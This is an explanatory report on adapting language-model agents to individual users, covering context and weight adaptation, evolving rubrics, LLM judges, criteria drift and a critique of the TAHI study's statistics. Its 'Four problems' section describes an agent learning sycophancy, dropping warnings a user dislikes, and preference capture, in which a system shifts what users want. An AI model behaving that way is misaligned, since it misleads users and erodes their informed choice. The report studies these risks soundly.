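# Adapting language-model agents to individual users during use: learning from interaction, changing rubrics, and the risks

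## What it means for an agent to learn from its user

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by using tools. It opens and edits files, runs code and sends messages to its user. A new agent handles every user in much the same way. Adaptation during use means changing how the agent handles later tasks based on what one user does while working with it, such as correcting a draft or rejecting a plan. Researchers also call this test-time adaptation, since "test time" is the machine-learning term for the period after training, when a model is in use.

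One reason for an agent to learn from its user is that people can seldom write down in advance everything they want from a piece of work, and often find out by looking at a draft. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, observe that users apply many of these unstated criteria repeatedly across tasks, while current agent systems leave most of the record of these interactions unused. Their system, TAHI, uses that record to adapt agents to their users, and 20 people used it.

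In this report, a session is one task that a user and an agent work on together, from the first instruction to the last revision. An interaction signal is anything the user does in a session that carries information about what they want, such as a message, an edit, a changed plan, a rating or a request that the user has to repeat.

### Context and weights

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each unit in the model's network influences the others. Training adjusts them. The context is the text the model receives before it produces anything, including the developer's instructions, the user's request, the files for the task, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions. A change in context can change the output while the weights stay the same. For example, adding the line "this user writes for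 biologists" to the context will change the model's drafts.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, so telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer from the AI news site Transformer, explains why. Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The safe way to add knowledge is therefore to retrain on the old and new material together, which is slow and expensive. If every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could also push a model towards racist output, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its original training over time.

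Context adaptation works within this limit by rewriting the text that the agent reads before it acts, without changing the model. Wang and colleagues divide this text into memory, which holds facts and preferences, and skills, which hold procedures as numbered steps. A user can read either file and correct errors. But the text can hold only what a person or model has managed to put into words, and the agent still has to follow it. It also takes up space in the context on every task.

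Weight adaptation changes the model itself, using data collected during use. It may pick up habits that are hard to put into words, and it does not lengthen the context. But people cannot read weights as they would read a note, so a user who suspects that the agent has learned the wrong thing cannot find the mistaken line and correct it.

The usual tool for weight adaptation is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The developer freezes the model's own weights and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that adds to them. Transformer compares the adapter to a sticky note that changes a recipe in a cookbook without altering the printed page. A model stores its weights in large grids, and a grid of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA builds the change to that grid by multiplying two thin grids, for example 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together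 hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent as many. An adapter is therefore small enough for a provider to keep one per user and remove it if it turns out badly. Its small size also means that LoRA suits small changes of behaviour, and Transformer doubts that it can handle large changes of skill.

### The loop, followed through one edit

Adaptation during use is a loop. The agent drafts something, the user reacts, and the system extracts a signal from the reaction and uses it to update the context, the weights or the rubric (the list of criteria it uses to grade the work). The next task begins with the update in place.

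Suppose a doctoral student gives an agent the introduction to her paper and asks for an abstract. The draft opens with "In recent years, language models have attracted growing attention across many fields." She deletes that sentence, leaves the rest alone and closes the session. The system now has both versions of the abstract and the difference between them.

For context adaptation, a language model reads the session log and turns the deletion into a line of memory. Wang and colleagues instruct their model to begin each line with "Fact:" or "Preference:", to merge new lines into the existing file without letting it grow much, and to drop details too specific to help elsewhere. The student's edit might become "Preference: open an abstract with the specific problem; no general remarks about the field." The skill file may need to change too. Wang and colleagues' example skill for writing abstracts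 begins with the step "write a motivating sentence", which is easy to read as contradicting the new preference.

For weight adaptation, the same edit supplies a training pair. The first draft is the worse answer to the student's request and the final draft is the better one. TAHI trains on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. For any draft y, let

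r(y) = log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to that draft, given the request, and π₀(y) is the probability that it gave before training on this session. The quantity that training pushes down is

loss = −log σ( β × [ r(better) − r(worse) ] )

σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. When training starts, π and π₀ are equal, so both values of r are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the version without the vague opening more than it did at the start. Wang and colleagues also condense the steps that led to the final version into a single attempt, so that the model learns to write such a draft without needing the user's corrections.

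The third update adds a criterion to the rubric: "The first sentence names the specific problem the paper addresses." The original draft fails this criterion, and the edited draft passes if its new first sentence names the problem.

A week later the student asks for an abstract of another paper. If the system adapts through context, the agent reads the new line of memory before it writes. If it adapts through weights, the model is now somewhat less likely to produce a vague opening. With either method, the system can also use the new criterion to grade the next draft. If she deletes another vague opening, the deletion is a further signal.

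All of this depends on a guess about why she made the edit. She may have cut the first sentence because the abstract was over the word limit and that sentence was the easiest to remove. She may also have thought the claim was untrue, or she may dislike such openings in abstracts but want them in a public talk. The memory line and the criterion each commit the system to one explanation, but both are in plain words, so she can see a mistake and correct it. The training pair doesn't include a reason. Its better draft is more direct than the worse one but also one sentence shorter, so the model may learn to write shorter abstracts.

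### Rubrics and language-model judges

The quality of an abstract is hard to measure, so it is hard to tell whether the update helped. A developer can write tests for code, and a program can check the answers to many mathematics problems against known ones, but no such program can establish that an abstract is good. Comparing it with a reference abstract also fails, because many different abstracts would serve the paper equally well, and which is best depends partly on who is asking.

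Rubrics are the common way around this problem. The word comes from education, where teachers mark essays against stated criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. They require the criteria to be written in natural language, to have explicit relations to one another, and to divide the judgment into independent parts that different evaluators can check with the same result. Rubrics differ in how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric gives the whole abstract a single mark, such as seven out of ten. An analytic one gives separate marks for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic one reduces each criterion to a yes-or-no question, like the one about the first sentence. TAHI uses an atomic rubric and scores a draft by the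 share of criteria it meets.

People are slow at grading and do not always agree with one another or with their own earlier grades, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs. In TAHI, the judge receives the task instruction, the list of criteria and the finished files, and marks each criterion as a pass or a fail. The user sees the results as green checks and red crosses and can overturn any of them.

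A fixed rubric would miss much of what the student cares about, because she hadn't mentioned opening sentences when she set the task. An evolving rubric is one that the system revises during or between sessions, based on what the user does. In TAHI, a language model writes the first rubric from the instruction alone and revises it after each round of the user's activity, and the user can edit the result. The rubric then records the user's standards as well as serving as a marking scheme.

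### One user or all users

A developer could also pool the student's edit with the reactions of everyone else who uses the product, and use them to update the single model that serves them all. If 7,000 of 10,000 users delete vague openings, the pooled update makes such openings rarer for everyone, including the 3,000 who had no objection to them. Pooling provides far more data, so one person's odd habits or bad judgment have little effect. An agent that learns only from the student can keep her preferences where they differ from the majority's. If it learns something wrong, only she is affected, but no one else's reactions can correct the mistake. A mistake in a pooled update reaches every user at once, as happened with the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

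Commercial products in late 2026 learn about individuals mainly through stored text. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three stages of ChatGPT's memory. From April 2024, the system saved notes during a conversation, mostly after a strong cue such as "remember this". A year later, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that compiles memories from past chats without being asked. The version it began releasing in June 2026 also revises notes as time passes, so that "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes "you went", and gives the user a summary to read and correct. Users still have an incomplete view of the personalization. OpenAI warns on its help page that the list of sources that may appear below a personalized answer does not necessarily include every factor that shaped it.

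Claude's memory takes a similar form. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026), the system keeps short files arranged by topic, adds to them while the user chats, and shares them between ordinary conversations and Cowork, the company's agent for longer tasks. Users can read, edit or delete each file. Memory is on by default for individual plans, but it excludes sensitive subjects such as health unless the user opts in. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users who delete a conversation must separately delete the memories that came from it.

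Companies also update model weights from use, but they use feedback from groups of people. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, turns its users' reactions into training signals for its coding model and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor was still exploring versions for particular organizations when they wrote. The startup Trajectory already works at about that level, according to Inc. Russia, with a platform that retrains open models on feedback from a client company's own applications. A separate adapter for each individual, as in TAHI, appears to be a research method for now.

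### Four problems

An agent that learns from its user's reactions can learn the wrong thing, such as sycophancy, and the scores may not show it. A sycophantic agent agrees with, flatters or mirrors its user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. If the student tends to delete warnings that her abstract overstates a result, a sycophantic agent stops giving them.

In preference capture, an adaptive system shifts what the user wants towards what it readily produces, or locks those wants in at an early stage, without the user's informed choice. The student might get the same style of abstract for three years because of a few edits she made in her first month.

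Evaluation drift is a change in what a score means because the rubric, or the judge applying it, has changed. Her first draft may have met eight of ten criteria, for a score of 80 per cent. After the criterion about opening sentences is added, the same draft meets eight of eleven and scores 73 per cent.

Criteria drift is a change in the person's own standards as they see and grade outputs. The student may have had no opinion about opening sentences until she read a vague one in her abstract.

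## The EvalGen study: why people's criteria change as they grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine software professionals grade a language model's output. They had originally set out to help developers check LLM judges, which need checking because they can make the same kinds of mistakes as the models they evaluate. Their tool, EvalGen, lets a developer check a judge by grading a small number of outputs.

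### From grades to checks

EvalGen is for developers who have written a prompt, run it on a batch of inputs, and want to find the bad outputs automatically. GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain language based on the prompt, such as a limit on length or a required tone. The developer edits or deletes these, adds others, and decides whether code or a language model should check each one. For example, code can count words, but judging whether a product description is positive throughout requires a language model.

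GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion. Each is either a short Python function or a prompt for an LLM judge, and it returns pass or fail. Having several candidates makes it more likely that at least one works and matches what the developer meant.

While EvalGen runs the candidates on the outputs, the developer grades some of the same outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A thumbs-up counts as a pass on every criterion, which saves time but makes the grades a rough signal. The tool alternates between showing outputs it estimates are likely to be bad and outputs likely to be good. In this estimate, failing a check that most outputs pass counts more than failing one that nearly all outputs fail.

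When the developer stops grading, EvalGen selects one candidate check for each criterion. It keeps the check that agrees best with the grades, provided it doesn't fail too many good outputs. The developer can then run the chosen checks on the ungraded outputs.

### Measuring agreement

A set of checks can go wrong by letting bad outputs through or by failing good ones. Shankar and colleagues measure both, and count an output as failed if at least one check in the set fails it:

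coverage = failed bad outputs / all bad outputs

false failure rate (FFR) = failed good outputs / all good outputs

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / [coverage + (1 − FFR)]

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 − FFR, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. Checks that fail every output have perfect coverage but zero alignment, because they also fail every good output.

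Suppose a user grades ten outputs and marks four as bad and six as good. The checks fail three of the bad ones and one of the good ones. Coverage is 0.75, the false failure rate is about 0.17, and alignment is about 0.79. The user then relaxes a criterion and decides that one of the three bad outputs the checks caught is good after all. The checks still fail the same four outputs, but those are now two of three bad outputs and two of seven good ones, so coverage falls to 0.67, the false failure rate rises to 0.29, and alignment drops to 0.69.

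Shankar and colleagues first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that generates criteria without human input. They graded all the outputs for two tasks themselves, chose EvalGen's criteria, and gave it 16 grades per task. In the first task, a model wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. EvalGen's four checks caught 73 per cent of the bad descriptions, against 49 per cent for SPADE's nine, and both systems wrongly rejected 39 per cent of the good ones. In the second, a model extracted facts from 84 conversations between doctors and patients. Both systems caught only 33 per cent of the bad outputs, EvalGen with three checks and SPADE with five. Human choice of criteria therefore helped catch more bad outputs in only one of the two tasks.

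### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

The evidence for criteria drift comes from a separate user study. Shankar and colleagues recruited participants through a Twitter post and took the first nine who had built products with language models, including software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Their task was to evaluate how well GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags as entities. Participants could change the prompt, and three did. Each participant had up to 40 minutes with the tool and thought aloud while working.

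Six participants began by asking EvalGen to suggest criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions, and two graded some outputs first. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted. They typically removed some suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

Many became unsure as they graded, though, and said things like "I guess." Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and at first they rejected any output with an exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. A sixth participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and wondered whether a name taken from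 a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol. This participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22 because people need criteria to grade, but they work out their criteria by grading. Participants who started by grading still refined their criteria later, and some participants went back to change earlier grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A system that learned from those grades would have learned a standard the participant no longer held.

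Participants also interpreted the hashtag criterion differently. One wanted "Nike" left out entirely if the tweet contained "#Nike", while another wanted the name kept and only the symbol removed. EvalGen gave both the same check for the # character, which matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. A plain-language criterion can therefore look right to a user even though its check tests for something else.

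At the end, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well the checks matched their grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

### Whether the criteria ever settle

Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers face a similar problem. Teachers often revise a marking scheme as they find common errors in a pile of assignments, and then regrade earlier work. An evaluation tool could likewise ask its user to regrade outputs after changing a criterion. But unlike a pile of assignments, the output of an agent in daily use keeps growing.

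Shankar and colleagues doubt that participants would have settled on their criteria after another hour or two, because participants were adjusting their criteria to what the model did, and a new model or prompt could set off further changes. They compare this to the law, where judges keep refining a standard as new cases arrive, and cite the US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1964 that he knew obscenity when he saw it. They also ask whether "alignment" with a user's criteria is achievable, or whether the work of checking the evaluators is never finished.

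The EvalGen study shows that people's criteria can change early in an unfamiliar task, but it cannot show whether they keep changing. Nine developers spent one short session on a task that most of them took as given. People who have never thought about extracting names from tweets will naturally have few settled standards at the start, and none of the developers returned a week later to grade again.

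### Discovered or constructed

The participants who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have wanted "most" from the beginning and worded the criterion badly, in which case grading helped them discover a standard they already held. Or they may have had no view about exceptions until grading required one, in which case they created the standard on the spot.

Psychologists have studied the same question about preferences in general. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people form many of their preferences only when asked for them, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar. He compares these preferences to the calls of a baseball umpire who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

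Much of his evidence comes from gambles. In an experiment he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets. The safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. When players chose between them, they picked each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent priced the riskier one higher. Even among players who had chosen the safer bet, 87 per cent did so.

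If the players had a fixed ranking of the bets, their answers to both questions should have reflected it. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price in money draws people's attention to the amounts of money in the bet, while they give more weight to the chance of winning when choosing between bets. In a related experiment, such reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

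Writing a criterion and grading an output are also two ways of asking what someone wants, so there is reason to expect their answers to differ. Someone writing a criterion has to think of a general rule, while a grader reacts to whatever stands out in the output. Lichtenstein and Slovic warn on the back cover of their later book, *The Construction of Preference*, that people may build preferences from whatever cues are available, "even when these cues lead us astray." When someone grades an agent's work, many of those cues come from the agent.

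Constructed preferences can still become stable. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in market experiments that used repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A scientist who has written 50 abstracts may similarly have firm standards, even if she formed them by reacting to drafts.

### What a recorded criterion represents

How a system should treat new criteria depends on which reading is right. If the doctoral student in the earlier example discovered a dislike of vague openings that she already had, the new criterion corrects an incomplete list. The system can then apply it to her earlier abstracts, and with enough drafts the list should approach what she wanted all along, whichever drafts she saw. Wang and colleagues found that their evolving rubrics caught 16.0 to 22.3 per cent more failures than rubrics written by language models or people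 alone, which fits this reading but doesn't rule out the other.

If the student constructed the standard, a different draft might have led her to a different one, and the agent helped shape it by writing the draft. Saving the standard as a rule could make a passing reaction permanent, which is one route to preference capture. Slovic describes a similar problem in medicine. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that doctors who explain treatment options help construct their patients' preferences, and should do so consciously and without dominating them. For an agent, that could mean showing the student more than one kind of opening before saving a rule, keeping the draft that prompted it, and asking her later whether she still agrees.

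The most direct evidence on the two readings comes from *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* by Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024; final version 2026). Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then revised them after seeing three model outputs. The criteria changed in more than one way. After an output recommended a paleo diet, a dietitian added a criterion ruling it out. The output seems to have reminded her of something she already knew from her profession. Other additions followed features of the outputs. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual layout beforehand and an average of 1.4 each afterwards, and one asked for a bulleted list after seeing differently formatted answers. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are drift or overfitting, in which people fit their standards too closely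 to the few examples they have seen. Everyone saw the same outputs, so we can't tell from this study whether different outputs would have led to different criteria.

Five language models did the same exercise, and their criteria followed the outputs more closely than people's did. The models seldom wrote criteria about errors or gaps in them. One model added a criterion requiring an explanation of the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A system that asks a language model to infer new criteria from a draft could therefore turn the draft's faults into requirements.

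Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, watched 12 practitioners refine a model's scores for material such as essays and résumés, and found that they too worked out their criteria gradually. One practitioner asked whether the criteria would ever be exhaustive. The study is not fully independent of EvalGen, because three of the researchers worked on both.

A person's grades can also vary while their priorities stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers score the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Agreement between the two scores was moderate, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet the weight that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues supplied the eight qualities, so participants could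 not add new ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned a language model to the first round of scores and used it to choose new ideas. Participants rated these 0.29 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than the AI-generated ideas in the first round. But their scores for the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points, and the improvement disappeared after the researchers corrected for this. The 0.44-point rise was not statistically significant, however, so the correction is uncertain. Some apparent drift may be noise, and a system that rewrites its rubric after every inconsistent grade would be responding to that noise.

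Careless grading can also look like drift. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who rated chatbot answers over three rounds relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions. Their evaluations also shifted between rounds. Adding criteria helps little if the user grades all of them from one general impression.

Even when a user has a clear criterion, the system has to write it down and apply it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that adding short, concrete examples to criteria made LLM judges agree more with human graders. Having a language model expand the criteria reduced agreement by 15 to 20 per cent, probably because the rewriting changed their meaning or emphasis. The student's own sentence, with her deleted opening as an example, may therefore make a better criterion than a model's elaborate version.

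A well-written criterion does not guarantee a good verdict either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8 per cent did with the model Gemma and 32.2 per cent with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may be faulty, although the researchers checked their quality by hand. Still, judges that so often keep their verdict when the criterion is reversed may also miss smaller changes that a user makes, such as relaxing "all" to "most".

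## The TAHI study: adapting agents to individual people

Wang and colleagues followed people for longer than the EvalGen study, in which developers worked on one unfamiliar task for at most 40 minutes. Each of their 30 participants completed 20 tasks with an agent, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. The agent changed after every task for 20 participants and stayed the same for the other ten. The researchers tested whether the agent's first draft on a new task would come closer to what that person wanted.

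### The interface

In most chat products, a user who dislikes a draft has to describe the problem in a message. Wang and colleagues modified Agent Cowork, an open-source program, so that users could also act on the work directly.

A session begins with the user's instruction. The agent replies with a plan that divides the task into steps, each with a description, a file to produce and criteria for checking that file. The user can change any of these. The agent then works through the plan, and the finished abstract or chart fills the main panel of the screen, where the user can edit it directly. For example, a user can drag a chart's legend to another corner, and the software turns the movement into a change in the chart's code that the agent can read. Users can also comment on passages of an abstract, but the chart version has no such feature. In both versions, users can send ordinary messages,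 reword criteria, overturn grades, and correct the agent's memory and skill files.

The agent reacts only when the user triggers another round. It then receives the whole session so far, including the latest edits, and revises its draft. The session ends when the user takes no further action.

### Learning through context

The agent runs on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes the agent's memory and skills. Wang and colleagues tried open models for this in early experiments, but the models' notes were not good enough to reuse.

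After each session, Sonnet reads a log of the user's actions and updates the two files, following separate instructions for each. The memory file has to stay at about the same number of lines. Every agent starts with an empty file, so the first few sessions probably determine the file's length, and later preferences have to fit into the same space as earlier ones.

The instruction for the skill file gives priority to the latest session instead. Sonnet must add steps whenever the new log shows new work, and it uses the old file only as background. Suppose that in session 12 the doctoral student from the earlier example asks for one paper's abstract to end with a sentence about ethical risks. Under the memory instruction, Sonnet should drop a detail this specific to one task, but the skill instruction would lead it to add a step. Her next abstracts could then all end on ethical risks until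 she deletes the step. Wang and colleagues do not report results for the two files separately, so it is unclear which contributed more to the results.

### Learning through weights

For the participants in the weight group, the system instead trains a LoRA adapter after each session, using DPO on pairs of solutions. A solution here is the sequence of actions that produced a draft, such as creating a file, running a script and editing the result. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its logarithm is a sum:

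log π(solution) = log π(action 1) + log π(action 2) + … + log π(last action)

Each term depends on the instruction, the earlier actions and the state of the files at that point.

The raw record of a session would make a poor training example. If the student's final abstract came after a weak draft, two messages and a deletion, a model trained on that record would learn to write the weak draft first and wait for her to fix it. The system therefore merges all the edits, including hers, into a single edit, and leaves out the steps in which the agent only read files or the user triggered a new round. The resulting example goes directly from her instruction to the final abstract, although the agent did not do so in the session.

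Training uses the DPO loss given earlier, with this condensed solution as the better answer and the first draft as the worse one. In short form,

loss = −log σ( β × margin )

A solution's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training on this session. The margin is the final solution's log-ratio minus the first draft's.

Wang and colleagues do not give their value of β. If it is 0.1 and the two log-ratios are +2 and −1 after some training, the model is about 7.4 times as likely to produce the final solution as it was at the start, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the first draft. The margin between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying it by β gives 0.3. σ(0.3) is about 0.574, so the loss is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. With β at 0.5, the same margin would bring the loss down to 0.20. With a higher β, a smaller change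 to the model is enough to lower the loss, which limits drift.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If they were −1 and −4, the loss would still be 0.55, even though the model would have become less likely to write the version the student wanted. The probability of the first draft would have fallen by a larger factor. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that the agent has learned to write her abstract.

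*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also finds DPO more stable than the alternatives for personalization, but warns that training on badly chosen pairs can improve the objective while the text gets worse for the user. The risk is greater when the preference signals are noisy or automatically generated, because superficial features of style can then dominate the loss. TAHI chooses its pairs by position in the session. Pairing the first draft with the last worked better than pairing every earlier draft with every later one, or pairing drafts a minimum number of rounds apart. Quality usually rose over a whole session, but not reliably from one round to the next.

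*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that a user may improve a draft only partly, leaving the final version far from the best answer. DPO handles this better than plain imitation because it assumes only that the edited version is better than the original. One session yields few such pairs, so Wang and colleagues sample new drafts from the model during training and pair each with the same final version. They always treat the new draft as the worse one, without checking that it is. If training works, the user should find some of these new drafts acceptable.

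The alternatives to DPO did worse in preliminary tests. REINFORCE, an older reinforcement-learning method, scores the agent's own attempts and makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Wang and colleagues used the rubric score as the reward, with an optional penalty for each action the user had to take. The method can strengthen only what the agent already produces, and the agent kept producing solutions that scored between 0.3 and 0.4 out of 1. DPO avoids this problem because it gives the model a finished solution to move towards. The low scores are puzzling because the unadapted agent's first drafts met 69 to 83 per cent of the criteria in the main experiment, though the preliminary runs may have differed in other ways. Self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the user's later feedback teaches a copy that cannot, also did worse than DPO. The paper's explanation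 is that with so few examples it helps to train directly towards the finished solution, but it gives no scores for this comparison.

### Who took part and what they did

The 30 participants formed six groups of five. In each domain, one group used an agent that adapted through context, another used one that adapted through weights, and a third used one that never changed. Each participant completed 20 tasks, for a total of 600 sessions.

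The writers were computer-science doctoral students in their second year or later, from five universities. They received the title and introduction of a paper and had to write its abstract. The chart makers came from Handshake, a recruitment network, and had experience analyzing data in fields such as healthcare, business and psychology. They received a description of some data and the intended style, and had to make a figure as a web page.

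The tasks came from prize-winning papers presented at AI, language-processing and human-computer interaction conferences in 2025. After adaptation, the agents worked alone on a held-out test of 30 more tasks in each domain, taken from prize-winning papers of 2023 and 2024. Participants were not working on their own papers, so they may have cared less about the result. The published abstracts are also easy to find online, and the Qwen model's training data may include many of them. That would raise the scores of both adapted and unadapted agents and leave less room for improvement.

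The main measure is the solo success rate, the share of rubric criteria that the agent's first draft meets before the user has helped with that task. On the seventh task, for example, the agent has learned from six sessions but has only the instruction for the seventh. For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran the unadapted agent on the same tasks and graded its drafts against the same rubrics, which came from the participants' sessions. They also graded the final draft that the user and agent reached together.

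### Results

| Group | Unadapted first draft | Adapted first draft | Final draft with user | Held-out, unadapted | Held-out, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, writing | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Context, charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Weights, writing | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Weights, charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |

All figures are percentages of criteria met. The adapted agents did better in every comparison, by 3.7 points in both writing groups and by 9.9 and 12.1 points in the chart groups. On a rubric of 15 criteria, 3.7 points is about one extra criterion met in every two abstracts, and 12.1 points is almost two extra criteria per chart. Adapted first drafts closed 45 to 55 per cent of the gap between the unadapted draft and the final one, so users still had about half of their corrections to make, if each criterion counts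 as one correction.

These are averages over all 20 tasks, including early ones on which the agent had learned almost nothing, so they probably understate how well the agents did by the end. Wang and colleagues do not report how the gain grew from task to task, or whether users needed fewer rounds of revision in later sessions, although reducing revision is a stated purpose of the method.

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 4.5 to 20.9 per cent. These are relative gains, so a rise from 81.7 to 85.4 counts as 4.5 per cent. Three of the four gains match the paper's table, but the one for charts with weight adaptation does not. The table shows a rise from 69.0 to 81.1, which is 17.5 per cent. A gain of 20.9 per cent would require an adapted score of about 83.4 or an unadapted score of about 67.1.

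The held-out results have a similar problem. The paper's introduction reports gains of 3.2 to 6.6 per cent for context and 4.8 to 5.2 per cent for weights. The table gives 2.4 to 3.7 per cent for context and 5.7 to 5.8 per cent for weights, close to the figures in the results section. The introduction's ranges do not match the differences in percentage points either, and may be left over from an earlier set of results. The paper's second version contains both sets of figures, but the table is safer to use because it includes the scores themselves and most of the text agrees with it.

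### Five people per group

Wang and colleagues report that every improvement is statistically significant. They compared the adapted and unadapted agents on 100 matched tasks in each group, using paired t-tests, which assume that the 100 differences are independent. But the tasks came from only five people, each with a single agent that carried what it had learned from one task to the next. If one person's preferences are simple and consistent, their agent may improve on all 20 of their tasks, and those 20 improvements amount to little more than one independent result.

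A standard correction multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between gains from the same person. With 20 tasks per person and a modest correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The standard error is then about 1.7 times as large, and the 100 tasks provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. On the 20 tasks done with users, both writing results have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which correspond to t-statistics of roughly 2.0 to 2.6. Dividing these by 1.7 gives 1.2 to 1.5, which is too low to be significant. The chart results have smaller p-values, so they are more likely to remain significant. The actual correlation is unknown because the paper does not break the gains down by person.

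The simplest remedy would be to count how many people improved. But even if all five people in a group improved, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625, so no single group is large enough to pass the usual 0.05 threshold on that test.

Adaptation probably raised these agents' scores on these users' rubrics, since the scores rose in four separate groups of people and again on the held-out tasks. How much a user outside the twenty studied could expect to gain is far less certain.

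### Context against weights

On charts, weight adaptation gained 12.1 points and context adaptation 9.9, but the two groups consisted of different people with different rubrics. On the same 20 tasks, the same unadapted agent met 77.0 per cent of the criteria in the context group and 69.0 per cent in the weight group. That eight-point gap is much bigger than the 2.2-point difference between the gains. The ranking also reverses when the gains are measured as a share of the distance to the final draft, with 55 per cent for context adaptation and 49 for weight adaptation.

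*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests both methods with the same model, a smaller Qwen, on the same 109 tasks, such as fixing faults in a code library or repairing database queries. The average success rate without adaptation was 28.8 per cent. Putting records of earlier attempts into the context raised it to 49.4 per cent, the largest gain from any single method. Adding weight updates raised it to 51.6 per cent. These updates used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at one task and favours those that beat the average.

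The records of the agents' actions suggest why the combination helped. With earlier attempts in the context, the agents spent less time looking things up but often skipped inspecting the current task and checking their work. Weight updates restored some of this inspection and checking. TAHI did not test the two together.

Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents, though, learned from automatic checks such as software tests, not from human users, and each round supplied 16 attempts to compare. Under those conditions, reinforcement learning has some successes to build on, whereas TAHI's agents seldom succeeded. The result shows that context can produce most of the improvement when tasks share an environment with facts to learn, such as the layout of a database. It doesn't settle which method is better at learning one person's taste in abstracts.

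Using Sonnet also complicates the comparison within TAHI. Sonnet writes the memory and skills, so the context group's agent may benefit from Sonnet's knowledge of good abstracts as well as from what the user did. For example, a user might write only "too long", and Sonnet might turn that into several sound rules about concise writing. The weight group's agent gets no such notes, but Sonnet may still influence the final drafts that the weights learn from, because it grades drafts and revises the rubric during every user's sessions.

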